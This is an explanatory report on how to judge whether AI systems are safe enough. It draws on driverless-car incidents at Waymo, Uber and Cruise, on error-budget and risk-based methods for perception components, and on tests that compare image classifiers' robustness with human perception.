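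Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for their purpose. The provider must declare that level in the instructions, but the Act sets no numerical threshold and doesn't use human performance as a benchmark. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against relying on them too readily, and overriding or stopping them. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since come into force.

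Whoever applies the words "appropriate" and "unreasonable" has to decide much of what they mean. In a report for Britain's defence science laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) observe that evidence can't support or refute a claim as vague as "adequately safe" until somebody breaks it down into narrower claims. An organisation that buys an AI can comply with all of these rules and still have to choose its own standard.

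### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo's taxis are a good test of whether beating the human average is enough. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. On that evidence, the taxis are much safer than the average driver. But in autumn 2025, they began driving past stopped school buses.

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the company's account of what went wrong. The taxis already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed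 how the taxis predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, a taxi waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But Blad reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year, some of them after the December recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

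At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence. A standard that covered only the software would have missed the remote assistant's error.

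Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Human drivers often do this. In a one-day survey during the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 American school bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes, which the trade magazine School Bus Fleet scales up to more than 38 million a year. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer is confident the company's taxis are safer around school buses than people are. He may be right, but these counts cannot settle the question, because a fair comparison would need to account for how often each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus.

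Even if he is right, the average is a poor standard for this fault. It combines dangers to different people, so fewer collisions between cars can offset a greater danger to children getting off a bus. It also doesn't show how errors spread. A person who ignores a stop arm makes that mistake alone, but one software release gave thousands of vehicles the same fault within weeks. Finally, a good average does not show that the operator can find and remove a fault, and whether it can is now under investigation.

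Waymo did not treat the rate at which people illegally pass school buses as good enough. Its safety board reviewed figures on that rate and then decided on a recall.

### The cost of waiting for a better machine

A stricter standard can also lead to more deaths, because people keep making their usual mistakes while the developer improves the AI. Several respondents to the British consultation made this argument against demanding more than careful and competent driving, and the Department for Transport accepted it.

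The argument for using an AI early is strongest where the evidence of improvement is good and the AI could quickly reach many people. Some invented figures show why. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on a certain set of journeys. A driverless car available today would kill 80, and a better one due in two years would kill 40. If today's car could take over every journey at once, waiting for the better one would lead to 40 more deaths. If it could take over only 5% of journeys in those two years, waiting would lead to two more. But if the estimate of 80 is wrong and the true figure is 120, waiting would save lives.

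The case for a lower standard is also stronger where the alternative to the AI is no expert at all. When there is a shortage of radiologists, some patients may otherwise face a long delay. Holding the AI to a standard based on a full team would protect these patients from a smaller risk than the one they already face from waiting.

The argument is much weaker against a restriction aimed at a known fault. Austin's schools asked Waymo only to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when children were using the buses. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which also mentions putting safety drivers in the vehicles. Pausing for a few hours a day would have kept most of the service's benefit. It would also have moved some passengers into cars driven by people, who pass school buses too, so the net effect is uncertain. But Waymo had the data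 on its cars' encounters with buses and could have been required to show that carrying on was safer.

An organisation may need to combine several of the standards below, such as a comparison with the existing team and a separate limit on one dangerous error.

| Circumstances | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| The AI replaces practitioners at random, errors are minor and people can correct them | The average practitioner |
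| The human average includes impaired or careless people, and the AI will also replace careful ones | A careful and competent practitioner |
| The cases already go to a leading specialist | That specialist's measured performance |
| The AI replaces one or more members of a team that check each other | The existing team's results, with limits on recalls and other added work |
| One failure could kill many people, or others stake their safety on a rule, as children do at a school bus | An absolute limit on that failure, whatever the average |
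| The evidence is uncertain, or one fault would reach many sites at once | A required improvement over people |
| No expert is available | Better results than people get now, with a minimum level of safety |

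## Tracing an error to the harm it can cause

A standard such as "at least as safe as a careful driver" applies to a whole vehicle or service, but developers often test the AI component on its own. To relate the test results to the standard, someone has to work out which of the component's errors are hazardous, meaning that they can cause harm by affecting a later decision in the situation where they occur. The same error can be harmless in one system and fatal in another, as two accidents with driverless cars show.

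### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The software had detected her early enough to avoid hitting her. According to the NTSB's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away.

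But the software kept changing its label for her and never classed her as a pedestrian. It classed her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times before changing to "bicycle".

These wrong labels affected the next stage of the software, which predicted where each object would go. Whenever an object's label changed, this stage discarded the record of where the object had been. It assumed that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along the lane. The woman was walking towards the car's path, but the software repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

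The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then another rule delayed the response. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that case it was designed only to give an alert and slow down gently, and it hit her at 39 mph.

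Seeing something move across the road would have given an attentive driver enough reason to slow down, without having to decide whether it was a vehicle or a bicycle. The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. She had spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

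The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved the woman, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber changed both rules after the crash. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even if it could not avoid a collision. Uber told investigators that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

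### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent's analysis is one part of the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the other part, by a law firm, deals mainly with what Cruise's staff knew and told the authorities. The public version of the report leaves out many details of the software.

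Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but the taxi then behaved differently from a human driver. After a collision, its software estimated which part of the car had been hit, using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The car had to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it had to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

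The taxi stopped briefly, then started moving again to pull over, with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

The car had no need to pull over, because it was already in the outermost lane. Its software did not accept the spot as a place to stop because its digital map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. That driver would not have needed to know which side of the car was hit.

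Cruise's software also had trouble labelling the pedestrian consistently. But Exponent found that this did not contribute to the decision to pull over, because the collision rule treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. In Tempe, the prediction rule made the same kind of error dangerous. A test that only counted wrong labels would lower both systems' scores, and would not detect Cruise's error about the side of the impact.

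### A budget for crashes

Accident investigators start from the harm and work back to the error. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this before anyone is hurt. It quotes two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its software correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the software's accuracy affects the crash rate.

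Their method fills the gap hazard by hazard. For each one, such as running into a stationary car, analysts estimate how often the situation arises (the exposure), how often the component then makes a pattern of errors that could cause a crash, and how often such a pattern does cause one. The three estimates multiply:

chance of a crash from this hazard ≤ exposure × rate of the error pattern × chance that the pattern causes a crash

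Each factor is an upper limit, so the product is one too. Adding the results for all the hazards and an allowance for any unlisted ones gives an upper limit for the whole component. Developers can also start with a total they are willing to accept and divide it among the hazards.

Suppose an operator will accept four crashes in every billion short stretches of driving from errors by its object detector. It might divide the total like this:

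| Hazard | Allowed crashes per billion stretches |
|---|---|
| Failing to see a pedestrian who is crossing | 2.0 |
| Failing to see a stationary car ahead | 1.0 |
| Failing to see an oncoming car during a turn | 0.5 |
| Hazards that nobody has listed | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

The allowance for the stationary car is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. If the car approaches a stationary vehicle in one in 10,000 stretches (10⁻⁴) and the error pattern always causes a crash, the pattern can occur in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ of those approaches, or one in 100,000.

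The operator can divide this figure further by viewing conditions, since detectors usually do worse in some of them. Suppose visibility is good in 90% of approaches and poor in 10%. The detector could make the dangerous pattern of errors in 2 approaches per million when visibility is good and 82 per million when it is poor, and still meet the target on average, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10 per million. But someone who travels mostly at night or in the rain would face a much higher risk than someone who does not. Whether that is acceptable is a separate decision.

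### Ten missed frames

A driverless car examines its surroundings many times a second, so it can usually tolerate one missed frame. Suppose it will hit the stationary car only if the detector misses that car in ten frames in a row. To work out what miss rate per frame the budget allows, developers need to know whether the misses are independent.

If misses are independent between frames, the probability of ten in a row is the miss rate raised to the tenth power. This stays at or below 10⁻⁵ if the detector misses the car in at most about 32% of frames. But if a detector that misses one frame always misses the other nine, the miss rate itself can be no higher than 10⁻⁵, or 0.001% of frames. The same safety target therefore allows a miss rate about 30,000 times higher when misses are independent.

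The 32% limit also applies only if the whole approach lasts ten frames. A run of misses is more likely in a longer approach, so over 55 frames the limit for independent misses falls to about 22%.

Salay and colleagues suggest that misses caused by rain may be close to independent, because the drops move between frames. But a car with an unusual reflective surface looks unusual in every frame, so a detector may miss it repeatedly. A detector that misses 30% of frames at random would meet the budget, while one that misses one car in 10,000 in every frame and makes no other mistakes would exceed it tenfold, even though its average miss rate is only 0.01%.

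Common accuracy scores do not distinguish many brief misses from one long one. Over a minute at ten frames a second, a detector that misses a car in 10% of frames could miss it for a tenth of a second at a time, or for six seconds without a break. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator test that feeds artificial errors into driving software and varies the share of time for which a vehicle disappears separately from the average length of each disappearance.

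The arithmetic also applies when an AI replaces one of two mammogram readers. Suppose the AI and the remaining radiologist each miss 15% of cancers, and 80 of the women screened have cancer. If the misses are independent, about two cancers will get past both readers. If the readers always miss the same cancers, 12 will. The AI's sensitivity is the same in both cases, so the service needs to test the AI on the cancers that its radiologists tend to miss.

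### The calculation on real data

Salay and colleagues tried their method on software that detects objects with lidar, a laser sensor. The test data came from daytime driving in clear summer weather, mostly in a small German city. They assumed a car with a top speed of 40 km/h that received ten frames a second. Its tracking software would lose track of a stationary car ahead only after the detector had missed it nine times in a row.

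The researchers used physics and simulation to work out that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for just under half a second, or five frames, would cause a crash. For that to happen, the detector had to miss the car in at least 14 frames during the approach, which could last up to 55 frames. They then measured how often it missed a car directly ahead, ignoring its other mistakes. They looked separately at crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

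| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate used in the calculation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on approaches with 14 or more misses | about 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The limit comes to about one approach in 10,000 when each kind of scene is weighted by how common it is. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but account for 89% of that risk.

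The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes than elsewhere, so the high figure isn't evidence that crowds confuse it. The figure is high because the researchers used the top of a 99% confidence interval, which is very wide with only 67 frames. With the measured rate of 4.5%, the same formula gives about one approach in 10 million. The result justifies collecting more crowded scenes but not yet retraining the detector.

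The researchers assumed that the car would meet a stationary vehicle at every junction, that junctions were 500 metres apart, and that 14 misses would always cause a crash. They calculated a rate of at most 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or about one crash per 125 hours of driving at ten frames a second.

No operator could accept such a rate, but most of the assumptions behind it are pessimistic. The exception is the assumption that misses are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector will probably miss throughout the approach. If all its misses were of that kind, it would fail to see about one stationary car in 19. The researchers' rate is therefore an upper limit only if the misses are independent.

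### Errors of equal size, unequal danger

The budget treats an error pattern as either hazardous or not. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how dangerous each error is in each situation. It applies this method to a camera that watches for other aircraft in place of the pilot. When the camera's software detects an aircraft, avoidance software determines whether to climb, descend or do nothing.

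Their risk function gives the harm to expect if the component makes a particular error in a particular situation. The researchers scored the harm at the moment when the two aircraft are about to pass, with a higher score for a smaller vertical gap. They then worked backwards one second at a time, calculating what the avoidance software would do if the camera had detected the other aircraft and if it had missed it, and what each choice would lead to, allowing for later misses. A cautious designer can average only the worst outcomes instead of all the possible ones.

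A simpler example from the same paper shows why one error can be more dangerous than another of the same size. A motor balances a rod upright, using a camera to measure how far it leans. Suppose the rod leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the right. If the camera reports 0.4, the motor still pushes the rod back towards upright, but if the camera reports zero, the motor does nothing and the rod starts to fall. Both readings are wrong by 0.2, so an ordinary accuracy score would penalise them equally.

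For aircraft, the timing of an error matters most. If the camera misses another aircraft that is still far away, it will have more chances to detect it, and if the two are about to collide, detection comes too late to help. A miss does the most damage when there is just enough time left to climb or descend. The researchers measured how much harm an error could do by subtracting the risk with no error from the risk with the worst possible error. The result is low when a crash is certain either way, because the error adds little risk.

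Corso and colleagues used these calculations to train the detector. They added a penalty for risky errors and generated more training images of the situations in which a miss would do the most damage, while keeping the total at 10,000 images. They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the two aircraft would have come within 100 metres of each other horizontally and 50 metres vertically if neither had taken avoiding action.

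The new images alone reduced the number of these near-collisions by 33%, the penalty alone reduced it only slightly, and the two together reduced it by 37%. The detector's ordinary scores hardly changed. Its sensitivity rose from 38% to 39%, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 78% to 79%, differences small enough to be chance variation between training runs. A buyer who saw only those scores would have thought the two detectors equally safe.

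The 37% comes from a simulation and is not an estimate of the benefit in real flight. The aircraft flew in straight lines and met almost head-on, and the original detector missed most of the aircraft in the test images. The researchers did not compare the system with a pilot, and they say their method does not guarantee safety. Their detector judged each image separately, whereas many real systems combine several images.

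### Scores based on what the car would do

Some researchers score a car's detector by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. PKL, an early measure of this kind, runs a planner twice, once with the true positions of other road users and once with the detector's output. The more the planned movement changes, the worse the score.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change in a car's path can be harmless and a small one disastrous. The car might make a wide detour around a traffic cone that does not exist, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. They propose measuring how far the detector's errors weaken the planner's preference for the best action.

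In one of their examples, a car two metres wide is driving along the middle of a road, and a cone stands near the left edge, out of its way. The planner assigns hard braking a value of −5. It assigns driving on a value of 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the car would hit the cone. With the cone in its true position, driving on is better by 5. If the detector places the cone two metres too far to the right, in front of the car, braking is better by 5. The preference has shifted by 10, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. By the same arithmetic, an error of five metres would place the cone near the opposite edge and leave both values unchanged.

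Li and Yang also tracked a detector over 15 rounds of training. A standard detection score tended to rise throughout, but neither their measure nor PKL improved significantly after the seventh round. The later training made the detector more accurate without making much difference to the driving.

In another test, they removed a stationary vehicle from the detector's output at various distances ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. PKL and a score weighted by distance rated the miss closest to the car as the worst. The new measure rated a miss at 30 metres as the worst, which was about the car's stopping distance. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have crashed even if the detector had detected the vehicle. Corso and colleagues found the same pattern with aircraft.

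Li and Yang have less evidence that their measure predicts real harm. They asked ten drivers which error was worse in pairs of situations that the measures ranked differently. The drivers agreed with the new measure over the standard detection score 82% of the time, and over PKL 61%. These figures reflect opinions about danger, not counts of crashes. Li and Yang work for QCraft, a self-driving company, and used its planner for most of their tests.

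Radiotherapy poses a similar problem. Before treatment, someone has to outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, which software can now do. Developers often score the software's outlines by their overlap with an expert's, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. Suppose an expert's outline of an organ contains 1,000 small cubes of tissue and the software leaves out 50 of them. The score is 2 × 950 ÷ (1,000 + 950), or 0.97, wherever the missing cubes are. Missing cubes on the far side of the organ from the tumour may receive little radiation anyway, but the treatment plan may give a high dose to those next to the tumour, because it protects only the tissue inside the outline. The tester has to calculate the dose to tell these cases apart.

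Scores that depend on a downstream decision apply only to the system that makes that decision. Li and Yang warn that results from different planners are not comparable. If a developer changes how hard the car can brake, or when it requests help from a remote assistant, the same detector errors may become more or less dangerous, so someone has to repeat the analysis.

### Unlisted hazards and guessed exposure

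The weakest figure in an error budget is usually the allowance for hazards that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US government list of situations that lead to crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and the researchers state that using it means assuming driverless cars crash in the same situations.

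Both accidents give reasons to doubt this. Human drivers know that people cross roads away from crossings, but the NTSB found that Uber's system was not designed to account for such pedestrians. A list of situations that lead to crashes is also unlikely to include a car that stops after hitting someone and then drives on to pull over.

The method also covers one component at a time and assumes the others work as designed. In San Francisco, the software misjudged the side of the impact and the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. Exponent identified the first error as the root cause and the second as a contributing factor. A budget for the collision software, set on the assumption that the map was correct, could have failed to account for both errors occurring together. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated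 Driving*, found no settled method for testing whether a car perceives its surroundings well enough to drive safely.

Exposure can also be little more than a guess, like the lidar study's assumption of a stationary vehicle at every junction. Any error in it carries through to the result. If the situation in the example with ten missed frames is ten times as common as the operator thought, the limit on independent misses falls only from 32% to 25% of frames, but the limit on fully dependent misses falls tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.0001%.

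For common situations, an operator can replace the guess with a count from its vehicles' records, but rare situations leave too few cases to count. According to Cruise, its driverless cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian, in the San Francisco accident. One injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

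## Turning human perception into testable requirements

An error budget limits how often a component may fail, but developers also need to know which images it must handle. A car's camera will meet frost, glare and blur, which can be so severe that nobody could see through them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used experiments with people to decide how much distortion a component should tolerate. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's decisions either. They turned this rule into automatic tests, using the recognition of cars in photographs as their example.

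### Choosing the changes and measuring them

The researchers started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong. The checklist covers problems with the light, the air or other medium the light passes through, the object, the camera and the software. The researchers kept the 954 entries that a single altered image could represent, which excluded software faults, effects that unfold over time and problems between several cameras.

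They then searched two software libraries for image changes that imitate these hazards. Of the 50 changes they found, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary smoothly from slight to severe. They kept one change per checklist entry, which left eight. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus.

The software's settings are a poor guide to how much a person would notice. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. The researchers therefore built a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, using two existing measures of image quality. One measure detects whether people could see the change at all. The other, called VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, where 1 means all of it. If the change is invisible or improves the image, the visual change is 0. Otherwise:

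visual change = 1 − VIF

An image that keeps 30% of its visual information therefore has a visual change of 0.7. On a poster about the method, Hu and colleagues show an image with artificial frost at 0.71, which they consider a reasonable test, and one at 0.96, which people cannot recognise.

### Finding where people start to fail

About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, did the same job as the software. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and answered "car" or "not car". The researchers used the short display and the noise to limit how much the brain could reprocess the image, which they considered fairer to the software. For each of the eight changes, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

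The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and used a statistical test to find two limits. The first is the level at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. The second is the level at which answers to the altered image stopped matching answers to the original as often as they did after a barely visible change. The researchers repeated the experiment for four of the changes with CIFAR-10, a set of very small, blurry-looking photographs:

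| Image change | Accuracy limit, ordinary photographs | Same-answer limit, ordinary photographs | Accuracy limit, small photographs | Same-answer limit, small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
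| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

These limits depend partly on the size of the experiment. With more answers, the statistical test would detect smaller drops in performance, so the limits would be lower.

### Two requirements

Hu and colleagues define two requirements, one for each limit. Correctness preservation requires the component to be at least as accurate on images altered within the accuracy limit as on the originals. To check this, the tester needs labelled data, meaning images with known right answers.

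Within the same-answer limit, prediction preservation requires the component to give the altered image the same answer as the original at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. This check needs no labels, so a developer can run it on footage from its own cameras.

Each requirement can catch a fault that the other misses. Suppose a component is right on 900 of 1,000 clean photographs and on 900 of the frosted versions. It has preserved its accuracy, but the frost may have caused 50 new mistakes and removed 50 old ones, changing 100 answers. A component that gives the same answers on both sets repeats its mistakes on the frosted photographs.

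### Testing a model

The researchers tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, by drawing 200 batches of 50 photographs and adding random amounts of Gaussian noise up to the limit of 0.91. The model was 99.53% accurate on the originals and 99.08% accurate on the noisy versions, an estimated shortfall of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061.

To pass, a model has to show with 95% confidence that its true shortfall is zero or less. The researchers check this by adding 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate:

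0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

The result is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on prediction preservation, where the same sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085.

This failure is weak evidence that noise harms ResNet50, because the estimated shortfall is smaller than one standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model could pass only if it were one percentage point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. ResNet50 was already within half a point of 100%, so it could not improve by that much. Larger batches would make the test more precise.

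The method is also stricter with software than with people. It assumes that people are unaffected by a change until the data show a drop, but that software is affected until the data rule out a drop.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. On the ordinary photographs, the models lost only an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and for some changes a few models met the prediction requirement if the uncertainty in the estimate is ignored. On the small photographs, the estimated losses were 0.8 to 8 points, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

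The tests also ranked some models differently from an existing benchmark, which applies each change at five preset strengths. Under JPEG compression, one model came second of seven both on the benchmark and on correctness preservation, but last on prediction preservation. The paper reports that this model changed about 6% of its answers, but on a yes-or-no question it could have changed at most 4%, because it was wrong on 0.6% of the originals and 3.4% of the compressed images. The researchers may have counted changes between finer categories, such as from ship to truck.

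### Passing without seeing well

Both requirements compare a model's performance on altered images with its own performance on clean ones, so a poor model can pass. In the paper's small example, ResNet50 is right on one of three clean photographs and on two of six with altered brightness. Its accuracy is 33% both times, so it satisfies correctness preservation, but it fails prediction preservation because one of the six answers changed. A component that answered "not car" to every image would satisfy both. The requirements therefore need to be supplemented with a minimum accuracy on clean images.

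An unchanged answer can also mean that the model was hardly using the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests three models that answer questions about pictures, blurring the pictures in seven steps until even outlines disappear. Many answers never changed, and on one set of questions these were 93.3% correct, even though overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The models evidently did not need the lost detail to answer those questions. Prediction preservation would count such answers in a model's favour, but a model that can guess what is usually on a road may miss what is unusual.

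Each requirement averages performance over the whole range up to the limit, so good results in light frost can hide failures in heavy frost. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks can include many images whose answers hardly change under any corruption, and these reveal little about robustness. The requirements also count every missed car equally, unlike an error budget.

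### A glance is not an expert judgement

The human limits come from untrained people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Drivers and radiologists can look for longer. With more time, people would probably cope with more severe changes, so the limits may be too lenient on the software.

Extra time seems to matter most when there is nothing to find. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave 1,250 people and several AI models the same visual searches. Searches that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too. But when the target was absent, people took longer and so stayed accurate, while the models were strongly biased towards answering either "present" or "absent" in complex searches. A 200-millisecond display prevents that longer look, which matters for breast screening because nearly every image is normal.

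To apply the method to mammograms, a service would have to show altered images to radiologists at their normal working pace. It would also need to check whether the VIF scale suits X-rays, since it relies on the statistics of natural scenes.

Even a new camera may require a new human experiment. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 on the ordinary photographs but only 0.61 on the small ones, and for JPEG compression the limit fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Hu and colleagues argue that limits still apply to new images of the same kind, such as road scenes from one area taken with similar cameras. As evidence, they compared the full set of images with two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images, and found no difference in the human results. But the full set contains both subsets, so some agreement was to be expected.

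Finally, the rule sets no requirement for a component in conditions where people start to fail. Drivers crash in fog, and a car that saw only as well as they do could crash there too. Whether that is good enough depends on which people the car is compared with. Some software can already do better than people in such conditions. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that three models were more accurate than people when Gaussian noise pushed the visual change above 0.85. For components like these, the human limit is a minimum, and a developer could reasonably set a stricter requirement.

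### Locating objects as well as naming them

Most of what a driverless vehicle has to do is harder than saying whether a photograph contains a car. The vehicle also has to locate each object (object detection) and sometimes trace its outline (instance segmentation). *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to both tasks by splitting them into steps: locate the object, label it, then draw its outline.

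The split works because precision, the share of detections that are correct, multiplies across the steps. If a detector puts 90% of its boxes in the right place and gives 80% of those the right label, 72% of its detections are correct.

Crowd workers did each step separately, so the researchers could find a human limit for each. According to *Human Experiment*, a page of the study's supplement, the experiments covered only frost and brightness, and workers who drew outlines received the box and label in advance. Reusing the results for the first two steps can cut experiment time by a third.

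The researchers set the limit for the whole task at the lowest limit for any step. A component that passes every step also passes the whole task, because a product of positive numbers cannot fall if none of its factors does. *Reliability Requirements*, another page of the supplement, gives the proof. However, a component can pass the whole task and still fail a step. If frost cut correct boxes from 90% to 80% but raised correct labels from 80% to 90%, overall precision would stay at 72% even though the detector had become worse at locating objects.

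The study checked 13 widely used detectors, according to the abstract published by the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023). Two had the same overall score for detecting people, 0.39, but different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, the first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for labelling, while the second scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for labelling. The better choice depends on how the rest of the car uses the detector's output. Uber's software in Tempe needed steady labels, whereas a car that brakes for anything solid in its path has more use for accurate locations.

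### Whether newer models still fail where people do not

Shen and colleagues ran a larger version of the original experiment, with 7,718 people, 14 image changes and 16 categories of object. None of their models matched human accuracy across the full range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. Retraining closed part of the gap. A standard ResNet-50's average accuracy under one kind of blur rose from 47% to 65% after further training on images from a set of about 12,000.

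By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on many distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the older tests had become too easy because models now train on huge sets of web images that already include blurred, noisy and compressed ones. They created six artificial distortions that a model is unlikely to have been trained on, such as breaking the picture into bent vertical lines or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory.

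The best model roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did clearly better on the other three. People still did better than every model on the most severe vertical lines. The best model can differ from one distortion to another, so these results do not show that any single model would match people on all six.

Blur has remained difficult for longer. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that models combining vision and language handled many common changes fairly well but were more affected by noise, blur and snow. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked distortions by how hard people found them. The models they tested usually outperformed people on nearly clean images but often did worse than people under strong blur. However, most of those models are several years old.

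Some recent models also react to changes that people do not notice. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a row of four roses, identical except that one had a blur too slight for a casual viewer to see. When told to choose one at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and all 50 in Chinese. Because the task was to choose a rose rather than recognise one, this does not show that such a blur would make the model mistake a rose for something else.

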